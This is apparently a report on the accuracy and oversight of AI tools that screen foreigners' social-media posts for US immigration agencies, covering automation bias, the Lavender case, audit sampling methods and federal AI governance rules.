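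Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people accepted more of an aid's mistakes when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People also sometimes reject a machine that is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew fired after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

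How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. By the same logic, officers will uphold more mistaken flags if they can uphold a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to dismiss it.

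### When people and software do better together

AI assistance can make human reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this in debt cases, using requests for default judgments (court rulings against people who have not answered a claim). Reviewers checked whether each request met a list of requirements, such as proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt. With an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 per cent, and they worked 24 to 34 per cent faster.

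The reviewers in that study had everything they needed in the file and could check each suggestion by reading the cited passage. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments with similar results, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easy to verify and could increase it otherwise. A reviewer of Sami's file can similarly check a translation against the original, but can't look up a passage that shows whether he has a "proclivity for violence".

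A clearer display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked AI agents' work for mistakes. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies of people and AI making decisions together. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), they found that the combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but brought gains where the people were at least as good as the AI. That is a good reason to use human reviewers for Arabic posts, which native speakers judged far better than Qwen3Guard did in hate-speech tests by Sabadin and colleagues. The advantage disappears if the reviewer cannot read Arabic and relies on a machine translation.

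### The 2016 screening pilots

In April 2016, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, part of DHS, began a pilot in which screeners asked applicants for their social-media details and checked them with a tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the immigration agency found the tool's "match confidence" low and got better results from manual screening. The DHS inspector general reviewed this and other pilots in a 2017 report (OIG-17-40), but the number of accounts the tool confirmed is redacted in the published version.

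The inspector general found that the agency had set no benchmark beforehand, so DHS could not tell how high the match confidence needed to be, according to a second Nextgov article also headed *Watchdog* (2017). Another pilot, which used automated searches to find travellers' accounts, also had no measure of success. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), the tests did not track whether officers had linked accounts to the right applicants, or establish whether posts should be grounds for refusing entry. DHS nevertheless planned to base department-wide screening on these pilots. It accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set clear, measurable objectives.

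The pilots give some support for having people match accounts to individuals, although the agency itself judged that this gave "better results" and had no benchmark. The pilots provide no evidence on whether officers interpreted the posts correctly once they had the right account.

### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a case in which human review had reportedly shrunk to almost nothing. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army used a machine-learning system called Lavender to find suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets for bombing.

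Outsiders do not know exactly which features Lavender used. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine" that could use photographs, phone contacts and social-media connections. Someone's score might rise because they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changed phones every few months. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation about a tool it believes was Lavender or a closely related system. That tool learned from people the military already suspected and from a much larger unlabelled group, so it had no confirmed examples of harmless people. One of +972's sources said Lavender's training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives.

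The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the lists without checking why each person was listed or examining the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

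The reported 10 per cent error is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which corresponds to a precision of 90 per cent. Across 37,000 people it would mean 3,700 mistakes, even though the false positive rate among all of Gaza's residents would be under 0.2 per cent. The real number could be higher, because the same officer said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. Checking for women could not catch the errors that the sources described as typical, such as flagging a man who shared a militant's name and nickname, or one who had been given a militant's old phone. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds per person, or 37,000 hours at one hour per person.

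The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold set by officers, though he added that people made the final decisions.

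The officers' account also has weaknesses. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, notes that Fortune could not verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test such claims without access to the systems. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later press report, think the description of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted.

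These versions overlap more than they seem to. +972's sources also said commanders had deliberately accepted a known margin of error for junior suspects. One source defended the practice by saying, "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." If that is what happened, automation bias was a minor part of the problem, because even a perfectly alert officer who followed the procedure would have approved nearly every man on the list.

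### Fifteen thousand flags a month

Suppose a visa agency's classifier produces 15,000 flags a month and an officer spends five minutes on each. The reviews would take 1,250 hours a month, or full-time work for about eight people. At ten seconds a post, an officer can read 30 of Sami's 2,000 posts in that time. Reading every post by 15,000 people with accounts like his would take about 83,000 hours a month.

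At a precision of 1 per cent, only 150 of the 15,000 flags are right. An officer who handles 96 files in an eight-hour day will meet about one real case a day, with nothing to show which file it is. An officer who dismissed every flag would be right 99 per cent of the time, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that repeated false alarms often lead people to disregard a system. An officer who fears missing an attacker may instead uphold anything doubtful. Neither officer is likely to learn from experience, because the records don't distinguish refused applicants who were harmless from those who were dangerous.

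The base rate also limits what a careful reviewer can achieve. The table assumes officers keep 90 per cent of the correct flags, except in the first row, where they approve every flag.

| Wrong flags that officers uphold | Real cases upheld | Harmless people upheld | Share of upheld flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 150 | 14,850 | 1% |
| 20% | 135 | 2,970 | 4% |
| 5% | 135 | about 740 | 15% |
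| 1% | 135 | about 150 | 48% |

Officers who clear 95 per cent of the harmless people do valuable work, sparing more than 14,000 of them. But about 85 per cent of the people whose flags they uphold are still harmless, and the human approval on those people's files makes the flags look more reliable.

Heavy workloads probably make these results worse, although the research on time pressure alone is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving cases one by one "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Mackler makes a similar point about ICE's planned round-the-clock monitoring, comparing its nearly 30 contractors with a platform ICE has also bought that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the contractors need to read only what the software selects. But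 even if 28 of them worked on the same day and spent five minutes on each flagged post, they could check only about 2,700, so the software would have to discard all but one post in three million.

### What would make review a safeguard

An agency could start by limiting flags to the number its officers can examine properly. Raising the threshold does this, but the system then misses more real cases. Reviewers can't catch those cases because they see only what the system sends them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer.

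Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Sami's officer could read the original post, the surrounding thread and a random selection of his other posts, make a judgement, and only then see the score. This takes longer than glancing at a highlighted sentence, and the flag would still have some influence because the officer knows that something brought the file to the queue. Mixing in some unflagged accounts would make a file's presence in the queue less of a clue.

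Dismissing a flag should take no more effort than upholding it, and a dismissal should be final unless new evidence appears. Even an Arabic-speaking officer with plenty of time may be unable to tell what Sami meant by the post that repeated his friend's angry sentence, because the friend's message is missing. The form therefore needs a third answer, "cannot tell", and the agency needs a rule that an unresolved flag does not count against him.

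## How could an agency's error rates be measured?

An inspector can estimate how often an agency's software is wrong by drawing two random samples, one of people the software flagged and one of people it did not. Independent reviewers then judge every file without knowing which sample it came from.

American border officials have used part of this method since 1995. *Land Ports of Entry*, a 2019 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how Customs and Border Protection (CBP) does it. A computer randomly picks vehicles that officers have already cleared, and officers then search them thoroughly. Anything they find is something the ordinary inspection missed. To estimate how many serious violations it missed in total, CBP multiplies the rate of serious violations in the sample by the number of travellers it let through without a closer look.

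Agencies more often count their own activity. CBP said that screening air passengers before departure had led it to stop about 22,000 high-risk travellers in fiscal year 2015. FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs need better metrics, baselines* reported that GAO told CBP to set performance measures and baselines, since a count of people stopped doesn't show how many were dangerous. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that the FBI had not finished its required assessments of bias, safety and performance when the Justice Department published its 2025 list of AI uses.

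In the earlier example, an agency's software flagged 15,000 of 1.5 million foreign students as possible plotters. This time, nobody knows how many of the 1.5 million students are real plotters.

### Write down what counts as a correct flag

The inspector first needs a definition of a correct flag that a reviewer can check. A flag on a person might count as correct if the person attempted a violent offence, or made concrete preparations for one, within two years of the flag. A flag on a post might count as correct if the author seriously threatened to injure someone. "Hostile attitudes" is too vague to check, and nobody can observe a plan that exists only in someone's head.

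A loose definition of a correct result makes software look more accurate than it is. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, examined studies that American prosecutors cite to show that trained police officers can tell what kind of drug has impaired a driver. One study reported that officers were right 94 per cent of the time, but it counted them as right whenever a laboratory found any drug other than alcohol, even if they had named the wrong kind. Another highlighted a figure of 83.5 per cent, although officers had correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for only 43 per cent of drivers. An agency could similarly inflate its software's accuracy by counting a terrorism flag as correct when the investigation found only an expired visa.

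The inspector should also fix the software version, threshold, sample sizes and pass mark before anyone judges a file. The statistical guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) hold only under this condition. If the software fails, the agency can study the mistakes and improve it, but must then test it on new people. Otherwise the agency can keep testing until the software passes by luck. A program with a one-in-20 chance of passing a test by luck has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, identified a similar problem in legal work, where teams often stop searching the first time an estimate reaches their target and, on average, have found less than they claim.

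The people in the test must resemble those the agency will screen, and the developers must not have used their data in training. The Durham police kept the two sets of data separate by training their reoffending tool on custody cases up to the end of 2012 and testing it on 14,882 cases from 2013. But Scantamburlo and colleagues note that the police could not observe whether suspects who stayed in jail would have reoffended. A visa agency has the same problem with students it refuses, because nobody will learn what they would have done in the country.

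### Sample the flagged people

The inspector draws 400 of the 15,000 flagged students at random, and reviewers find that four of the flags are right. The estimated precision is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. Probably about 150 of the 15,000 flags are right, but the number could plausibly be from 40 to 380. If reviewers checked 1,600 flagged students and found 16 correct flags, the interval would narrow to between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent.

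The same 400 files give a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate. Even if 380 flags are correct, more than 14,600 of the nearly 1.5 million harmless students were flagged, so the rate is very close to 1 per cent.

Reviewers will be unable to decide some files however long they spend on them. The inspector should report these separately and calculate precision twice, counting them first as wrong flags and then as correct ones. Reporting only the higher figure would assume that every undecided flag was correct. If reviewers cannot decide 60 of the 400 files, precision lies between 1 and 16 per cent before allowing for sampling error.

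### Sample the people the software passed over

An inspector who reviews only flagged files cannot tell how many plotters the software missed, no matter how many of those files they review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two imaginary populations in which the flagged people are identical. In one population nobody else is a plotter, and in the other everybody else is. The inspector would see the same evidence in both.

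So the inspector also draws 3,000 of the 1,485,000 unflagged students, and reviewers find no plotters among them, though there may still be some among the rest. If a share p of the unflagged students were plotters, the chance of finding none in n files would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. In general, when an event does not occur in n cases, its true rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

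Here 3/n is 0.1 per cent, or about 1,500 people. If the software caught about 150 plotters and missed between zero and 1,500, its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 91 per cent. The inspector has shown that nearly all the flags are wrong, but not whether the software catches most plotters or very few.

The table shows how many unflagged files reviewers would have to read, without finding a single plotter, to do better.

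| Missed plotters the inspector wants to rule out | Miss rate if the software caught 150 | Unflagged files to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 or more | 91% | 3,000 |
| 150 or more | 50% | 29,000 |
| 15 or more | 9% | 270,000 |

If two reviewers each spend an hour on every file, the samples of 400 and 3,000 would take 6,800 hours, or a year's work for about four people. Reviewing 270,000 files would occupy more than 300 people for a year. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no way of choosing files can avoid this growth in workload without assumptions about where the missed targets are. CBP faced the same problem when it considered extending its random searches to commercial lorries. Violations were rarer there, so it would have needed a large sample, and each search took longer.

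The rule of three also gives the number of tests needed to support a claim of very few false positives. The NSA's slides on SKYNET gave a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program's rate is no higher than that, an inspector would have to run it on about 37,500 known non-targets without an error. If the program made one error, the inspector would need about 59,000.

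The selection has to be random, which is difficult in practice. GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001) describes an inspector at Los Angeles airport who monitored two lines of passengers but always made his "random" selection from the same one. At a land crossing, auditors watched officers give a selected car only a brief look. Customs had estimated that it caught 15.3 per cent of serious violations at land borders and 20.4 per cent at airports, but GAO considered these figures potentially unreliable because of such lapses.

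### Borrow from legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when software searches millions of documents for those relevant to a case. To find out what the software missed, they draw a random sample of the documents it rejected and count the relevant ones. This is called an elusion test, and elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

Many lawyers settled on a sample of 2,399 documents because it gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". In the student example, two percentage points of the unflagged group would be 29,700 people. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains more broadly that when vendors quote such margins, they mean only that they drew a sample of a certain size.

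Elusion can also be low when the software misses every plotter. If there were 150 plotters among the 1.5 million students, for example, it would be only 0.01 per cent. An inspector who reports elusion should therefore always report the range of possible miss rates as well.

Sampling by score band can make better use of the reviewers' time. Suppose the inspector divides the unflagged students into the 15,000 who scored just below the threshold, the next 135,000, and the remaining 1,335,000. Reviewers read 1,000 files from each band and find four plotters in the top band and none in the other two.

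| Score band | Students | Plotters found in 1,000 files | Estimated missed plotters | Plausible upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 15,000 | 4 | 60 | 150 |
| Middle | 135,000 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Lowest | 1,335,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

The inspector now knows that lowering the threshold would probably catch about 60 more plotters but add nearly 15,000 wrong flags. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 30 students from the top band and might easily have missed all of these plotters. But the upper limit for the lowest band is now 4,000, so the inspector knows less about plotters to whom the software gives the lowest scores. Sampling by score band therefore makes sense for choosing a threshold, and simple random sampling for checking whether there are plotters the software cannot detect at all.

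Inspectors can also study rare targets by planting test cases. CBP ran 213 covert tests at land crossings from 2013 to 2018, including attempts to enter with false documents and to bring contraband past dogs and scanners. An inspector could test a copy of the agency's software with realistic threats written by people who know the language and the platform. This would quickly reveal some weaknesses, but it would measure how well the software catches imitations, and real attackers may write differently.

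### Do not rely on the agency's case files

An agency might offer its records of past investigations instead of paying for new samples. But it mostly investigates people it has flagged, so its records reveal few of the people it should have flagged but didn't. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem "selective labels", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Police searches have the same problem. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out that a researcher learns whether someone was carrying contraband only if the police searched them.

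The effect can be large. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan missed five of 55 cancers, a miss rate of 9 per cent. But doctors gave biopsies to three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers that the scan found and 50 that it missed, so the miss rate is really 43 per cent. The false positive rate falls from 42 per cent to 9 per cent.

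This correction works only if doctors chose people for biopsy on the basis of the scan alone, and it is unreliable when they find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected miss rate would be 23 per cent. With one it would be 13 per cent, and with none, zero. An agency that has investigated only a handful of unflagged people should therefore not rely on a formula to correct its miss rate.

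Reviewers must also investigate both samples equally thoroughly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a method looks more accurate than it is when people with positive results get a better follow-up test than people with negative ones, but acknowledges that giving everyone the same test may be unethical. Similarly, an inspector cannot justify searching the phones of 3,000 students whom nobody suspects just to calculate an error rate, and even reading their public posts is an intrusion. The inspector should use only records the agency already holds, keep them away from its case officers and delete them afterwards, with an exception agreed in advance for an imminent threat to life. The report should state that reviewers limited to these records will also miss some plotters.

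### Have two people judge each file blind

Reviewers should see the evidence, but not the score or whether the software flagged the person. The inspector can mix the two samples so that the order doesn't reveal who was flagged. In the drug studies, by contrast, officers could question and search the drivers before predicting what the laboratory would find. One study recorded 434 confessions and 682 predictions. Kane calculates that 64 per cent of the predictions followed a confession if officers predicted a drug whenever a driver confessed.

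Two reviewers should judge each file separately, so that the inspector can measure how far they agree. A simple percentage can mislead when targets are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 100 files and each calls ten of them threats, but only five of those are the same files. They agree about 90 of the 100 files, mainly because most are obviously harmless. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing their disagreements with the number expected by chance:

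α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The reviewers disagree about ten files, while chance would produce about 18.1 disagreements, so alpha is 0.45. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Yu and colleagues cite a convention that 0.6 or more is "substantial" and more than 0.8 "nearly perfect". In their study of hateful Reddit comments, they reached 0.6 by repeatedly discarding the labels of whichever annotator a program rated least competent. Researchers can reasonably do this to remove people who click at random, but an inspector who did it to two conscientious reviewers would hide how vague the agency's category is.

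Skilled reviewers can disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collected figures for overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number at least one marks as relevant. Overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers, and only from 0.60 to 0.81 even when one expert judged the same documents twice.

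These disagreements limit what any test can show. If a reviewer mislabels ten files in 100, a perfect program will appear to make ten mistakes. A test against the reviewer's labels therefore cannot show that a program is better than the reviewer. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, where they trained a program to predict which State Department cables from the 1970s officials had classified. Among the unclassified cables that the program scored as most likely to be secret, they found hundreds that were mislabelled in the records, so some of the program's apparent mistakes were the officials' own. They called for double-blind tests of how consistently officials make these decisions, because the error rate to expect from people is otherwise unknown.

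A program can do better than the people who trained it, because their random errors partly cancel out. In Cormack and Grossman's data, a program trained on junior lawyers' labels agreed with a senior expert slightly more than the junior lawyers did. Cormack and Grossman could discover this only because they had the expert's separate judgements for comparison.

When targets are rare, even careful reviewers can greatly inflate the estimate of how many were missed. If they wrongly call one harmless student in 100 a plotter, they will report about 30 plotters in the sample of 3,000, and scaling up would add nearly 15,000 false cases to the estimate. A second panel should therefore re-examine everyone the first calls a plotter. Reviewers can also overlook real plotters, so the inspector should mix some planted cases into their files. If they miss one planted case in five, and overlook real plotters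 at the same rate, the upper limit of about 1,500 missed plotters rises to nearly 1,900.

### Report each language, group and stage separately

Software can treat two groups unequally even if its precision, like its accuracy, is the same for both. Suppose 100,000 of the students write mainly in Arabic, and the software flags 5,000 of them and 10,000 of the other 1.4 million. If 1 per cent of the flags in each group are correct, precision is equal. But the software wrongly flags about 5 per cent of the harmless students who write mainly in Arabic and only 0.7 per cent of the other harmless students, so those who write in Arabic are about seven times as likely to have to explain a harmless post to an officer.

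Each group needs its own sample. If only 40 of the 400 reviewed files were in Arabic and none of those flags was right, the true precision for Arabic could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The inspector should draw several hundred files for each major language and give the interval beside every figure, so that nobody mistakes an estimate from a tiny sample for a precise one.

The inspector should also record which step failed for each wrong flag. A reviewer can check whether the account belongs to the student, whether the translation matches the original, whether the text meets the written definition, and whether the officer who saw the flag upheld or dismissed it. The agency can then fix the step that failed. For example, retraining a text classifier will not help someone whose file contains posts by another person with the same name.

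An agency must keep results for software alone separate from results for software and officers together. Cormack and Grossman criticise a law firm's study in which a generative AI tool found 88 per cent of relevant documents and an older machine-learning tool found 64 per cent. Only the older tool's figure was limited to documents that junior lawyers had also approved. Without that limit, the older tool found 97 per cent, though people would have had to review far more documents. The gap between the two original figures mostly reflected how differently the junior lawyers and an expert understood relevance.

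### Test the same flags with and without context

For a system that flags posts, the inspector can repeat the researchers' context experiments on the agency's own flags. One group of reviewers judges a random sample of flagged posts, seeing only what the software received. Another group judges the same posts with the original language, the images, the date and the surrounding conversation. The inspector then reports how many judgements changed and in which direction.

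Reviewers who do both rounds may remember their first answers. The annotators whose labels Anuchitanukul and colleagues analysed did both rounds, three months apart. Yu and colleagues used separate groups, one of 375 people who saw the context and one of 299 who did not. This avoids the memory problem, but two groups will disagree about some posts even if they see the same thing.

A third group can separate the effect of context from ordinary disagreement. Suppose the second group, which sees the context, labels 120 of 400 flagged posts differently from the first group. The third group judges the posts without context, like the first, and labels 40 of them differently from the first. Ordinary disagreement therefore accounts for about 40 of the 120 changes, and context for roughly 80, or 20 per cent of the flagged posts. The inspector can repeat the test with the screen officers use, to find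 out whether they have enough context to catch the mistakes.

It would also help to record what share of reviewers considered each post a threat, as Xenos and colleagues did for toxicity. If context reduces that share from nine in ten to six in ten, a majority still sees a threat, but the case is much weaker. When the inspector cannot supply the context, such as the restricted message that Sami Haddad was answering, reviewers should mark the post "cannot tell" instead of guessing.

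### Set the acceptable error by what happens to people

The acceptable error rate varies by use, because the harm depends on what the agency does after flagging someone. At a precision of 1 per cent, an agency that refuses a visa to everyone it flags turns away 99 harmless students for each plotter.

If a wrong flag does harm H and acting on a right one prevents harm B, acting on every flag does more good than harm only when precision is above H / (H + B). An agency that refuses visas at a precision of 1 per cent is assuming that letting in a plotter is at least 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing a student. It might defend that assumption if the plotter would otherwise kill many people. But the calculation leaves out other options. If an interview would clear most of the 99 students wrongly flagged for each plotter at little cost, refusing them all is unjustified even if it does more good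 than harm.

The agency should set the standard before the test, for each consequence and for misses as well as wrong flags. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) similarly recommends that, for software that screens medical and scientific studies, the people with a stake in the result set the maximum acceptable loss in advance, according to the consequences of missing something. For serious consequences, the inspector should compare the standard with the lower end of the precision interval. In the student example that is 0.3 per cent, which would mean more than 300 harmless people flagged for each real target. The agency would then have a reason to pay for larger samples, because uncertainty would count against the agency instead of the students.

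### Keep sensitive figures from targets, not from inspectors

Agencies may object that publishing error rates would help dangerous people avoid detection. Detailed figures could do so. If a smuggler or attacker learned that a program missed 80 per cent of threats in one language and 10 per cent in another, he would know which language to use. Publishing only the program's overall precision would not help him in this way, and it would let the public judge how much to trust a flag. If precision were 1 per cent, for example, 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

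Inspectors can examine the detailed figures in secret and publish their conclusions. GAO did this in 2019 with CBP's random vehicle searches. The sample size and the rate at which CBP intercepted serious violations were too sensitive to publish. But the auditors saw the rate, and reported publicly that from 2015 to 2018 CBP set its target below the rate it was already achieving.

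## Who can inspect these systems, and what may they see?

GAO's auditors saw the interception rate that CBP kept secret, then published their judgement of it. This comes close to accountability as Mark Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

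The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An audit office can expose waste, for instance, but a parliament usually has to force a change. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving out information. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. If an agency publishes a list of its AI tools and nobody has the job of questioning it, the agency has only informed people.

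A forum reviewing Sami Haddad's file would need to see the posts, the translations, the score, the threshold and the officer's reasons. It would also need the power to ask why the agency chose that threshold, and someone would need the power to stop the agency from using the software if the answer was poor.

### The budget office's rules

The main US rules on federal agencies' use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, places extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that several uses are high-impact, including social-media monitoring in law enforcement, risk assessments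 of foreigners who want to enter the country, and translation that directly informs a decision.

An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool must check the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these conditions or stop using the tool.

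The reviewer, however, works for the agency that wants to use the tool. OMB is outside the agency and can demand its records, so it is a forum in Bovens's sense, but its director and the head of DHS both answer to the president. The memorandum creates no rights for the public. In it, OMB also tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster, a second aim that can conflict with inspection.

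Agencies can also avoid some or all of the duties. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the high-impact rules or publish an inventory of their tools, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

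The intelligence exemption covers part of DHS. Just Security pointed out in early 2025 that the DHS inventory omits the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which may be using AI to analyse Americans' social-media posts, because the office belongs to the intelligence community. A 2024 framework for national security systems, summarised in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, required agencies to assess risks and catalogue their high-impact uses, but not to publish the results.

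OMB also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so M-25-21 does not apply to a program that only matches ICE's "threat-based keywords", even though such a program can lead officers to the same person's door as a trained classifier could.

### What counts as "a principal basis"

In January 2026 DHS listed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop reports that DHS exempted 46 uses presumed to be high-impact, including ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE's deportation officers find information in records such as warrants. DHS justifies the exemption by saying that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data". Those addresses can still determine which homes officers visit, even though they don't establish whether anyone is deportable.

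DHS is right that agencies need some cut-off for what counts as high-impact. If every program that contributed to a decision qualified, testers would spend time on software that cleans up postcodes. OMB accepts that a tool can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. But it also says that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency cannot justify an exemption by human review alone. Just Security argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, and that DHS has read the phrase too narrowly.

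Agency officials make this judgement themselves. They must record it in writing for the chief AI officer, who gives it to OMB on request.

### What the inventory leaves out

Most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Mackler reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the DHS inventory listed 23 for it. The higher number comes from records that Just Futures Law and two other immigrant-rights groups obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. DHS may have had acceptable reasons for leaving out some of the other 19, such as a different definition of AI, but outsiders could not check, because DHS decides for itself which tools are too sensitive to list. The same records showed 62 active systems at CBP, whose public page now lists about 60.

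According to FEDagent, the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, said its 2025 inventory was incomplete because legal restrictions on sharing information had led it to withhold some entries.

Many entries in the DHS AI inventory contain little that an inspector could use. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) examined the department's 198 entries for 2024. In 90 per cent of them, DHS had left blank the questions about adverse effects, differences between demographic groups and ways to appeal. Contractors were involved in 95 per cent of the tools, but only 16 per cent of the entries for those tools included any information about how well the software performed.

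The gaps were particularly wide for tools that monitor social media. Just Security found that CBP had obtained extensions for Babel and Fivecast that let it wait up to a year before describing their risks. For every other rights- or safety-impacting tool it had deployed, CBP repeated the same paragraph, saying that it had dealt with the risks and that details "may be law enforcement sensitive".

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline for high-impact tools to comply. It filled in most of the missing information on how it manages risks. It listed Hurricane Score as retired. ICE had used it since 2019 to estimate whether people awaiting immigration decisions would abscond. DHS also moved an airport screening tool called Answer Engine into the high-impact category but said that no appeal process was applicable.

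Other changes removed information. FedScoop reports that CBP downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. ICE, which had been using its licence-plate reader since September 2025, reclassified it as a pilot, which exempts it from most of the rules. ICE also deleted every entry about the reader's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that the file on a system gets thinner when DHS decides the system is less risky than it first thought.

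Researchers found all of these changes by comparing two public versions of the inventory, so publishing it does help. They could not make DHS explain any of the changes, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions before the article appeared.

### The privacy board and the civil rights office

In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, and its members can read classified records. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits it with a major role in exposing misuse of foreign-intelligence data. The FBI has admitted improperly searching that data for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

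The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. It has had only one, the Republican Beth Williams, since President Trump removed its three Democratic members in early 2025. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that letting the president remove members at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The government appealed, and in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling.

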